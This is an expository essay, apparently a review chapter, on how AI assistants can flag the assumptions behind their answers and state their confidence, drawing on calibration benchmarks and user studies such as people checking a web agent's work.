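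To learn whether menus work better than conversation, researchers have to keep the rest of the system the same. *ARCS* (2026) came closer to this than the DataTone study by building two interfaces, one conversational and one structured, that share most of their code and instructions. Eight people who regularly analyse tables asked three questions with each interface. With so few participants, the study can reveal usability problems but can't measure small differences in accuracy.

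A flag can mislead if it describes something other than what the program does. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) studied tools for questions such as how profits would change if prices rose. When models wrote these tools directly, 17% to 45% didn't work at all. Others looked fine but had the wrong goal or left out a limit given in the question, and only someone who read the code could tell.

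To fix this, the researchers had the model write a specification with named parts, such as the objective and the constraints, and then build the tool from it. On 405 questions, 52.42% of the specifications were correct at first and 80.42% after repairs to the wrong parts. About one in five was still wrong, but the mistake was in a named part that someone could check. The sales assistant can apply this principle by using one setting for both the calculation and the heading. If it writes "July to September" separately, the heading could name a different period from the one the totals cover.

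Other tools put the menus in the request instead of the answer. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) describes a prototype that turns phrases in a prompt into controls. A user drafting a blog post might get a menu with values such as "camera" and "battery", or a slider for how sarcastic the post should be. The prototype suggests the values, and the user can keep or discard them. It also saves each version in a branching diagram, so the user can try a different setting and return to an earlier version with a click.

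General chatbots offer a looser form of choice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Claude increasingly respond to rewriting requests with several alternative phrasings. It proposes a control that switches between the model's best guess and several alternatives. Most users could leave it on the best guess and switch when a choice matters to them.

### When a flag works

In a table, a flag usually goes in a heading or column label. In a program, one assumption can affect several separate lines, and Wu's tool, which links cards to code, often marked the wrong ones. A misplaced flag can be worse than stating the assumption in the summary at the end. If "net of refunds" appears above a column of order counts, the user will misread the counts and won't learn that refunds were subtracted from the sales figures.

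For a menu to work, the assistant also has to think of more than one reading. "Last quarter" has two likely meanings, so a menu can show both.

Switching has to be quick, or users will put up with a reading they don't want. The sales table has three flags with two settings each, so the assistant could calculate all eight versions in advance and switch between them instantly. Ten such flags would give 1,024 versions, and the assistant would have to recalculate on request. Recalculating a spreadsheet is still fast, but a research agent might need another half hour to redo a report for a different country, so it should ask about the country before starting.

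One switch can also make other flags out of date. Suppose only five of the 14 deleted rows fall in the fiscal quarter. After the user switches to that quarter, the note that the 14 rows would add $1,900 to the total is wrong, so the assistant has to recalculate the notes along with the table.

### Harder cases

Some assumptions govern the whole answer. If the assistant assumes that "quarter" means calendar quarter, that affects every number in a sales table. Repeating the assumption in each cell would make the table unreadable, so the flag belongs in the title. In a long report, someone may open page nine without seeing page one, so the assistant can repeat a short label on any chart or table that people are likely to copy and leave the menu of options at the top.

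Sometimes different readings of a question need answers with different structures. One reading of a database question might call for a list of customers and another for monthly totals, so changing a value in one table wouldn't turn one answer into the other. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes giving several answers, each paired with the interpretation behind it. It objects that single answers meant to cover everything tend to be long and don't state the interpretations clearly. Separate answers also take space, so they suit two or three readings better than ten.

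Open-ended choices are hard to fit into a menu. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives the example of an image generator asked for "a woman in a kitchen". The prompt leaves open the woman's age, race, body shape and clothing, and the kitchen's style, lighting, appliances and décor. Just five options for each of these eight features would give 390,625 combinations. The paper proposes showing a few clearly labelled alternatives and letting users control individual features or vary them at random. The designer still has to decide which features get a control. Users may also mistake a short menu for a complete list, though a box for typing another answer would help.

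When the options form a range, a slider can replace the menu. *Eviza* (2016) describes a system for asking questions about maps and charts. Given the request "find large earthquakes near California", the system interprets "large" as magnitude 5 or more and "near" as within 100 miles of the border. It gives each word its own control, so a user who disagrees can change the number without finding a better word than "large".

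A spoken answer can't show menus, and a listener can't skip ahead. Reading the end summary's three useful lines aloud would take about 29 seconds at 150 words a minute. The assistant could instead add seven words to the answer itself, as implicit confirmation does: "From July to September, net of refunds, West sold the most." This leaves out the deleted rows, which the assistant could mention if the listener asks for exact totals. If the figures will go to a client next, Nuance's advice suggests asking an explicit question first.

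Text that the user will forward has two readers, the user and the recipient. A board member who receives the sales table needs to know that it covers July to September, but can't use a "switch to gross" button in a printed copy. In a draft email to a client, "Thursday at 3 p.m. [I assumed you meant this week]" helps the user but would embarrass them if it reached the client. A reasonable rule is to keep in the text anything the recipient needs to understand it, and to put any question for the user in a margin note or in the chat.

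### Clutter, interruptions and forgotten flags

The most obvious objection to flags is that a page full of them is tiring to read, and repetition makes this worse. *Lexical Acquisition during Dialogues through Implicit Confirmation* (Komatani, Ono and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of question that a dialogue system can use to learn unfamiliar words, and found that repeating the same kind annoyed users. The study concerned conversation, so it is only indirect evidence about flags on a page. Still, the reasons for keeping a list short apply to flags too.

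Remembering the user's choices also reduces clutter. Once a DataTone user has chosen ice hockey, they don't have to make the same correction in later requests. But a user who wanted fiscal quarters for the board may want calendar quarters for a tax form, so the assistant should keep the plain label "August to October" even after it stops offering the menu.

Flags can also interrupt a reader mid-sentence, which is a bigger problem in a letter than in a table because people read a letter from start to finish. A margin note doesn't break up the sentence, and a faint underline that opens a menu takes up no space. However, the less a flag interrupts, the easier it is to miss, and even conspicuous flags don't always work. In the InkSync experiment, participants accepted more than half of the inaccurate edits despite a warning on the edit itself. A designer can therefore use less noticeable flags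 for choices that are easy to reverse, but should put the quarter in the title, where the reader can see it without opening anything.

Finally, a flag can stay in the work after it has served its purpose. The DataTone study ended once participants had their charts, so it offers no evidence about this. A program could list unresolved margin notes when the user tries to send or print a document. Deleting them automatically would be a mistake, because the user might never have read them, and the assumptions would remain in the text unmarked.

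Programmers often want to keep code comments that flag assumptions. A comment that reads "assumes refunds are positive numbers" is useful to whoever edits the program next year, but it becomes false if someone changes the refund format and forgets to update the comment. A short test that stops the program whenever a refund is negative can be more reliable, because the next programmer will find out about the assumption when it fails.

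## Confidence markers

A confidence marker, such as "probably", "80% sure" or shading behind doubtful words, shows the user how likely the assistant's choice is to be wrong. A flag such as "July to September" shows only what the assistant chose.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about intent

In the sales example, the assistant might be 99% sure that it added the figures correctly and 80% sure that the user wanted the calendar quarter. If the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 79%. Writing "79% confident" below the table would be accurate but not very useful, because many users would take it as a warning about the arithmetic. Writing "99% confident" would be worse, because it describes only the sum, and the user could conclude that the months are right too.

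The assistant should attach each confidence marker to the specific thing it is unsure of. If it has checked the totals but only the user can say which quarter they meant, it could write, "The totals match the file. I'm less sure that you wanted the calendar quarter."

### What calibration means

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an assistant marks 100 statements "90% sure" and another 100 "60% sure". It is well calibrated if 90 statements in the first group and 60 in the second are true. If only 75 in the first group are true, the assistant is overconfident in that group by 15 percentage points. If the second group still has 60 true statements, the average gap over all 200 is 7.5 points, which researchers call the *expected calibration error*.

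A well-calibrated confidence marker isn't necessarily useful. Suppose 80 out of 100 users want the calendar quarter and the other 20 want the fiscal quarter. An assistant that tells all of them it is "80% sure" they want the calendar quarter is perfectly calibrated, but no user learns anything about their own case. A second assistant first checks each file for signs of a fiscal calendar. It is 95% sure of the calendar quarter for 80 users and 20% sure for the other 20. If 76 of the first group and four of the second want the calendar quarter, this assistant is perfectly calibrated too. But it can give the second group the fiscal quarter and satisfy 92 users, while the first assistant satisfies 80 by giving everyone the calendar quarter.

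The *Brier score* measures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and each statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The first assistant scores 0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)², or 0.16, and the second scores 0.07.

### How well models' stated confidence holds up

Models tend to be too sure of their answers, especially on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but underconfident on easier science questions.

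To vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same, the researchers had models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and minimum age, and state the chance that the guess would be within a certain number of years of the truth. For a margin of one year, the models gave an average chance of 34.2%, while official life tables put it at 9.6%. For 20 years, they gave 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the margin, but by too little. The stated confidence of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

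Some newer models do about as well as a person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been there could answer, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

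Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. Some of them may still be well calibrated, because the Brier score also rewards knowing the answer. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. However, a perfectly calibrated model's expected score is never above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 clearly indicates bad calibration. It was one of the most recent Google models in the test, so newer models aren't necessarily better calibrated.

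Other results are more encouraging. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, models were right more than 90% of the time when they labelled their uncertainty as low. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. Steering the stated confidence towards this internal signal improved calibration. Part of the problem may therefore be how models report their doubt, which developers may be able to fix without adding to the models' knowledge.

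### Confidence about what the user meant

The questions in these tests have answers that don't depend on who is asking. The closest measurement for requests that leave something out is by Goloburda and colleagues. Their 16 methods of scoring confidence erred in opposite directions for different kinds of question.

Confidence scores are too low when a question has many acceptable answers. A model asked to name a desert animal might consider ten animals equally good and give each a probability of 10%, so its confidence in "camel" looks very low even though the answer is fine. When a question lacked a detail, the scores were too high. The models almost never asked for the detail. They consistently answered one reading of the question, and the scores showed less uncertainty about these answers than about plain factual errors. A marker based on such a score could therefore warn users when any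 of several answers would do, and fail to warn them when the right answer depends on what they meant.

Some models may do better by stating their confidence. For two of the five models tested, doing so was the best of the 16 methods on a mix of complete and incomplete questions.

This experiment tested whether models could identify incomplete questions. It could not test calibration about intent, because the questions did not come from real users with known intentions. A product team could measure this calibration by collecting cases in which the assistant was "80% sure" of a reading and asking a random sample of those users what they had wanted. Counting corrections would not be enough, since some users never notice that the assistant used the wrong quarter.

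An assistant can also estimate its doubt by sampling several interpretations of the same request and comparing them, as the system in *SIL* (2025) does with commands to an agent. If the sales assistant interprets "last quarter" as the calendar quarter in eight of ten samples, it could report 80%, but that number only measures how often the model chooses that interpretation. At a company where everyone works by the fiscal year, the chance that the user meant the calendar quarter might be 5%.

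### An experiment with highlighted code

A visual marker can draw on different kinds of uncertainty, and an early experiment found that the choice matters a great deal. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks. Each task came with a flawed program by Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and the programmers had ten minutes to correct it. Every programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on the words to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and once with highlights on the words that programmers were likely to edit.

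Codex writes a program one *token* (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability. For the second condition, the researchers highlighted tokens with a probability below 0.694.

The third condition used an "edit model" to predict which tokens people would change. To build it, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same three programs beforehand, with six working on each. A token's score was the share of those six who changed or deleted it, and the researchers highlighted tokens that at least four had edited. The two methods highlighted nearly the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters.

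| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes (limit of 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests the final program passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters the programmer added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit over showing no highlights. Programmers who saw the edit model's highlights were significantly faster than those who saw improbable tokens highlighted, but their advantage over programmers with no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The time limit probably hid part of the gain, because 70% of programmers in the other two conditions reached it, compared with 44% of those who saw the edit model's highlights. The differences in tests passed were not significant,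 so the study doesn't show that either kind of highlighting led to better programs.

It does show that the edit model's highlights changed where people edited the code. Programmers left unchanged 53.5% of the tokens that the edit model would have highlighted when they saw no highlights, and 35.3% when they saw them. Highlighting improbable tokens made little difference (76.8% were left unchanged without highlights and 73.9% with them).

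An improbable token is often correct. A programmer could call a variable "total", "result" or "sum", so a model may give none of these names a high probability, though all of them work. A probable token can also be wrong. One task required a function called "isUgly", but Codex wrote "is_ugly". The edit model's highlights marked this error, but the probability highlights did not. Another program added an unwanted 0 to every answer. The edit model highlighted only that 0, while the probability highlights fell on ordinary words such as "if" and "return", which were correct.

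The edit model had a large advantage because it was built from corrections people had already made to those exact programs. It could not score a new program, so the result shows the most that this kind of highlight might achieve. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general version on the edits that coding tools already record.

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), a study of 53,600 such edits, suggests what that model would learn from. Developers changed what the code did in 56% of the edits and improved its quality in 14%. In another 10%, they adapted the code to their own intent without changing much of what it did. They usually either kept a suggestion almost whole or removed it completely. A removal doesn't show which token was wrong, and an edit may not show whether the code was broken or just not what the developer wanted. The model would also learn nothing about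 mistakes that developers never catch.

In the experiment, highlights also led several programmers to assume that unmarked code was correct. One said of unhighlighted code, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine". In the task with the unwanted 0, deleting the 0 was enough to pass the tests, but the program still lacked a line for a special case. Three of the nine programmers who saw the edit model's highlights submitted the program without that line. About the same number did so in each of the other two conditions, but the three who saw the edit model's highlights finished sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average compared with 7.5 and 9.1 in the other conditions. The groups are too small to prove anything, but they illustrate that no form of highlighting can mark code that is missing.

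The programmers also saw sketches of other designs. They disliked a single score for the whole program because they would still have to find the error, and nearly all rejected exact percentages on each token. Some liked darker and lighter shading because it could show them where to look first. Many wanted to know why the model's confidence was low.

*HiLDe* (2025), a later tool, adjusts the model's uncertainty about each token by how important the choice is, which should keep trivial naming choices from being highlighted. A programmer can also read an explanation and pick an alternative, much as with an inline flag. In early trials of the tool, though, too many highlights overwhelmed people.

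### Shading, numbers and words

Shading seems to work no better on ordinary text. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw red shading behind improbable words.

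Shading raised people's agreement with the AI to 73.0%, compared with 67.4% for the group with no marker. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right, but also from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. This may be because people took the unshaded words as reliable, as some of the programmers had. A drawback of the diagram was that people who saw it clicked on fewer links to sources and did fewer web searches. The accuracy of people's final answers ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%, with no significant difference between the groups. Each marker had its own display and its own method of calculating uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the shading from the effect of the uncertainty estimates behind it.

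People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more exact than a label such as "high confidence". Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI about designs that included an "85%" confidence label. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most still preferred percentages to verbal labels. None of the reported interpretations concerned whether the system had understood the request, so "80% sure" beside a sales table would probably not prompt readers to check whether the quarters are fiscal or calendar.

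The team also ran an experiment with 5,151 people in the United States. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong. Most people also saw a marker of high or low confidence, which the researchers chose regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers marked with high confidence 3.77 on average and those marked with low confidence 3.62. In the same group, correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The marker therefore affected ratings as much as the answer's correctness did, but both effects were small.

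The form of the marker made little difference. People trusted the chatbot slightly more when the marker was a plain label than when it was a percentage, but this gap disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. A high-confidence marker on a wrong answer damaged trust more than a low-confidence marker on a correct one. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious markers may be safer. Each person judged only one answer, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone sees markers every day and learns how reliable they are.

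Words fit into a sentence more naturally than numbers, but they are vague. One reader may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%. A designer can make the assistant's wording consistent by tying each phrase to a range. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had models choose from a scale of ten phrases, in which "Likely" stands for 60% to 70% and "Highly likely" for 80% to 90%. Users who haven't seen the scale won't know these ranges, so the assistant could show the range beside the word or when the user points at it.

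A scale of confidence markers written in English also may not work in translation. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) sorted the phrases in models' answers by how much certainty they express. In GPT-4o's answers, 59% of these phrases weakened the claim in Japanese, while 80% strengthened it in Mandarin. In every language tested, people relied too heavily on strongly worded answers.

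### Whether hedges help people decide

*Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong output because the system or its explanation seems sound. A hedge such as "I'm not sure" should reduce over-reliance if it appears when the system is likely to be wrong.

By default, a model's explanations convey little of its internal information about how likely its answers are to be correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o with the models' usual explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' probabilities scored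 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people's estimates.

The researchers then varied the explanations, which began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure" and came in three lengths. People were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, even though longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If an assistant follows a hedge with a long justification, the length may therefore cancel part of the hedge's effect.

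To test the effect of well-matched hedges, the team kept only the cases in which the wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people estimated the models' accuracy much more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the answers they chose themselves on the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most of them didn't know the subject, so a warning that the model was unsure didn't help them find a better answer. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

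This limitation may not apply to hedges about intent. A user who reads "I'm not sure you meant the calendar quarter" knows what they meant and can correct the assistant at once. Hedges about intent could therefore be more useful than hedges about facts, but none of these experiments tested hedges about intent.

The wording of a hedge also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. For the sales table, a needless rejection might mean spending a few minutes rechecking a quarter that was already right.

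### Can a marker stand alone?

A confidence marker draws the user's attention to something without showing the alternative or the stakes. Suppose the assistant heads the table "Last quarter's sales (probably)". A user who notices "probably" still has to work out what might be wrong, and could suspect the sum, the refunds or the source file. If the word alone raised the chance of catching the wrong quarter from 0.2 to 0.4, it would be worth 9.6 minutes by the earlier formula. Naming the months, which needs no marker, was worth 28.8 minutes.

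The marker also doesn't show how much a mistake would matter, because confidence supplies only *p* in the formula. The assumptions about the refunds and the alphabetical order of the regions would both be marked "70% sure".

An even more serious objection is that an assistant won't mark a wrong assumption it is confident in. It can't express doubt about a choice it hasn't detected, and the research agents that Wen and colleagues tested often showed no sign of noticing the gap. If the sales assistant doesn't consider the fiscal quarter, it will present the calendar quarter without a hedge.

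If the assistant shades the refunds but leaves the heading plain, the user may assume the heading is safe. Suppose this lowers the user's chance of catching the wrong quarter unaided from 0.2 to 0.1. The expected loss from the unmarked quarter then rises from 38.4 minutes to 43.2, so the shading has to save more than 4.8 minutes elsewhere to give a net benefit. A designer can reduce this risk by explaining that the assistant marks only the doubts it has found, although people may not read the explanation.

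The best argument for confidence markers is that they help rank items the assistant has already chosen to show. This works particularly well when a mistake on any item would do about the same harm, as with the 14 deleted rows. The assistant might be 99.9% sure that each of 11 rows is a duplicate, but only 97% sure of each of the other three, which belong to a customer who often orders the same thing twice in a day. Those three rows would account for about 89% of the expected mistakes. If the assistant lists them first and explains its doubt, the user can check them and ignore the rest.

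Ranking is also easier for the model than calibration. If the assistant overstates its confidence in every row by the same amount, the percentages are wrong but the three doubtful rows still come first. Michael and colleagues found a strong link between confidence and accuracy even though their models were overconfident on average. A designer who doesn't trust the percentages can leave them out and write "check these three first".

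## Whether a list of assumptions helps people catch errors

The usual argument for showing assumptions is that users can then correct the wrong ones. They will do so only if the wrong assumption is on the list and they read it, understand it, recognise it as wrong and find changing it worth the effort. Modest losses at each of these five steps compound. If each step succeeded for 90% of the wrong assumptions that reached it, users would correct only about 59% of all wrong assumptions (0.9⁵).

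### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies in which people checked the work of a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent's software, Magentic-UI, shows a log of every step, with screenshots and short summaries.

In the first study, people used the software as it was. One task was to work out how much a family of four that visits the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save by buying annual passes. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The agent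 had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Participants found the log long and repetitive.

The researchers then made three kinds of summary of the agent's finished work and asked people whether each answer was right. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A cited summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions behind the answer, such as that a family buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

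| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The 65% and 39% are 15 and 9 correct judgements out of 23. Each kind of summary was also tested on different tasks, so the gap could be due to one set of tasks being easier. People with the specification went back to the original log more often (eight times, versus four with the flowchart), which may have both helped them find errors and slowed them down.

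For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the log itself. Clicking an assumption took the reader to the step or screenshot it came from. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the log alone. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays.

| | Log alone | Log with list | Effect size (g) | 95% interval |
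|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence in all judgements (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

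The effect size here is Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. In the last row, the difference of 1.18 points is about 0.88 times the spread, and the correction lowers this to 0.85. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

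### What a sample of twelve can show

It is unclear from the third study whether the list helps people judge answers more accurately, because the interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit. It is also uncertain whether the list helps people catch errors faster, because the interval for time saved includes zero.

The published averages imply that the list didn't help this group catch more wrong answers. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Total correct judgements out of 48 were higher with the list (37) than with the log alone (35) only because people with the log alone rejected two right answers, while people with the list rejected none.

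With so few wrong answers, random variation could hide a true change of about 28 percentage points in either direction, even if every judgement were independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70%, a study would need about 140 wrong answers per display, nearly six times as many as this one had.

Of the nine published intervals, only the one for confidence among people who accepted wrong answers excludes zero, and it barely does. If the list had no effect on anything and the nine comparisons were independent, at least one interval would exclude zero about 37% of the time. The result also comes from only 22 judgements.

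The list came with highlighted screenshots, links and a short summary, so the study can't separate the effect of the assumptions from that of the other items. Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves. This may have narrowed the difference between the displays, because people who redo the work can catch an error without reading the list.

### False reassurance

The rise in confidence would be weak evidence on its own, but other experiments have found something similar. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) had 14 people check eight answers from a web agent. For half of the answers, people saw working copies of the pages the agent had relied on, with its search filters in place and the relevant passages highlighted. For the other half, they saw links to the sources. They could read the agent's log in both cases.

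With the working pages, people's average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, and they took 130 seconds instead of 168 on the tasks they got right. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, people submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the working pages and 17 of 28 with the links. Some people checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, without examining whether those actions were right.

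In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. They became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw its explanation, they became more confident for the first time, but not more accurate. The experiment didn't use a list of assumptions, but it shows that information about an AI's work can make people more confident without clearly making them more accurate.

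Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offer several reasons for this. In their second study, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But a sensible plan doesn't guarantee that the agent carried out each step properly. The mere presence of supporting evidence also reassured people. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research that similarly found that people took explanations as a general sign of competence and did not judge each one on its content.

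A list of assumptions can have the same effect. One participant in the third study found the agent's steps, requirements and assumptions sensible and concluded that the result was correct. In the sales example, a user might agree with "July to September, net of refunds" and conclude that the table is right, even though the assistant has left August out of one region's total.

The green check marks beside the requirements may have added to the problem. The researchers had written the lists by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent's log recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. One participant said the check marks made the system seem "100% confident". Assumptions are choices, so a designer has no reason to put check marks beside them.

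The list may also have made people's doubts less useful for spotting errors. With the log alone, people's confidence in the answers they accepted averaged 5.05 when the answer was right and 3.64 when it was wrong, so doubt was a good reason to recheck an answer. With the list, the averages were 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones. If larger studies confirm this, users with a list could not rely on doubt to tell which answers to recheck.

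People can be overconfident without a list, too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the tests that participants had to run, but the researchers had warned them that these tests covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases in which a hidden defect remained, the programmer rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

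### From display to correction

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the lists themselves, so these experiments don't test whether a system would list an assumption that was wrong. Automatic tools like Wu's miss many assumptions, and agents' reports omit much of the information they have.

The agent's guesses about where the family lived show how easily a choice can go unnoticed. It consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington State when it looked up the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, but that the user lived elsewhere when it looked up the aquarium, where visitors have to tick a box to get the residents' price. The agent apparently took whichever option each website's layout made easiest, so it may not have noticed that it was making a choice.

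When the display showed few or no assumptions, two participants worried that it had left something out. This is a sensible worry, since a short list can mean either that the agent made few assumptions or that it detected few of those it made.

The evidence on whether people read the list is mixed. Many participants in the third study said they relied heavily on the requirements, and they also used the assumptions. But some found the amount of material overwhelming, and one expected to check only some of the requirements in everyday use. People often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A participant in the second study asked for the assumptions to be listed in order of importance.

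An assumption can be hard to understand before you see the result. In Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues' *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), some analysts couldn't tell from the listed assumptions and plan how the AI would calculate something. Participants often preferred to see a result first and make changes afterwards. This supports showing the sales table and its assumptions together, so the user can see how "net of refunds" affects the totals.

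People need to know what they wanted in order to recognise a wrong assumption. In the second and third studies, the researchers chose the requests and participants had to imagine having made them. Most of the requests had a single right answer, and participants said that the assumptions would be more useful in their daily work. A participant judging someone else's request to plan an aquarium trip can't know which state the family lives in, as the parent would. The studies may therefore understate how well people recognise wrong assumptions about their own wishes.

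The largest body of evidence on recognition comes from hospitals. Ordering software assumes that a doctor means the patient whose record is open, but doctors sometimes return from an interruption to the wrong record. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients. Orders for the wrong patient were significantly less common when the record showed the patient's photograph, and using the photograph took no extra time. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) studied a children's hospital system, using orders that were withdrawn and re-entered as a sign of this mistake. The odds of such an order were 40% lower when the record had a photograph.

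Patients with photographs may have differed in other ways from those without, so these studies don't prove that the photographs prevented the errors. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* nevertheless calls the evidence robust, while noting that researchers don't understand the limits of the practice well. A photograph lets a doctor see at a glance if the assumption is wrong. Few assumptions can be pictured so easily, though putting the months a table covers in its title works in a similar way.

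Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far programmers got with each hidden defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop-off was the 25 tasks in which they checked something, but nothing relevant. When programmers had evidence that exposed the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. A list of assumptions could direct people to relevant checks. However, the defects were violations of written requirements or failures in unusual cases, so the study is only indirect evidence about assumptions.

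In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer could rerun the supplied example without discovering this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. Programmers' fix rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the tasks, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular mistake.

The last premise is that a wrong assumption is easy to change. Three participants in the third web-agent study asked to modify the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had already tested this idea with 18 experienced analysts and three tools built on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. All three tools listed the AI's assumptions. In the chat version, the analyst couldn't edit the list and had to type a follow-up request to change anything. The other two let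 the analyst edit the assumptions and generated code from them. One of these worked step by step, and the other handled the whole task at once.

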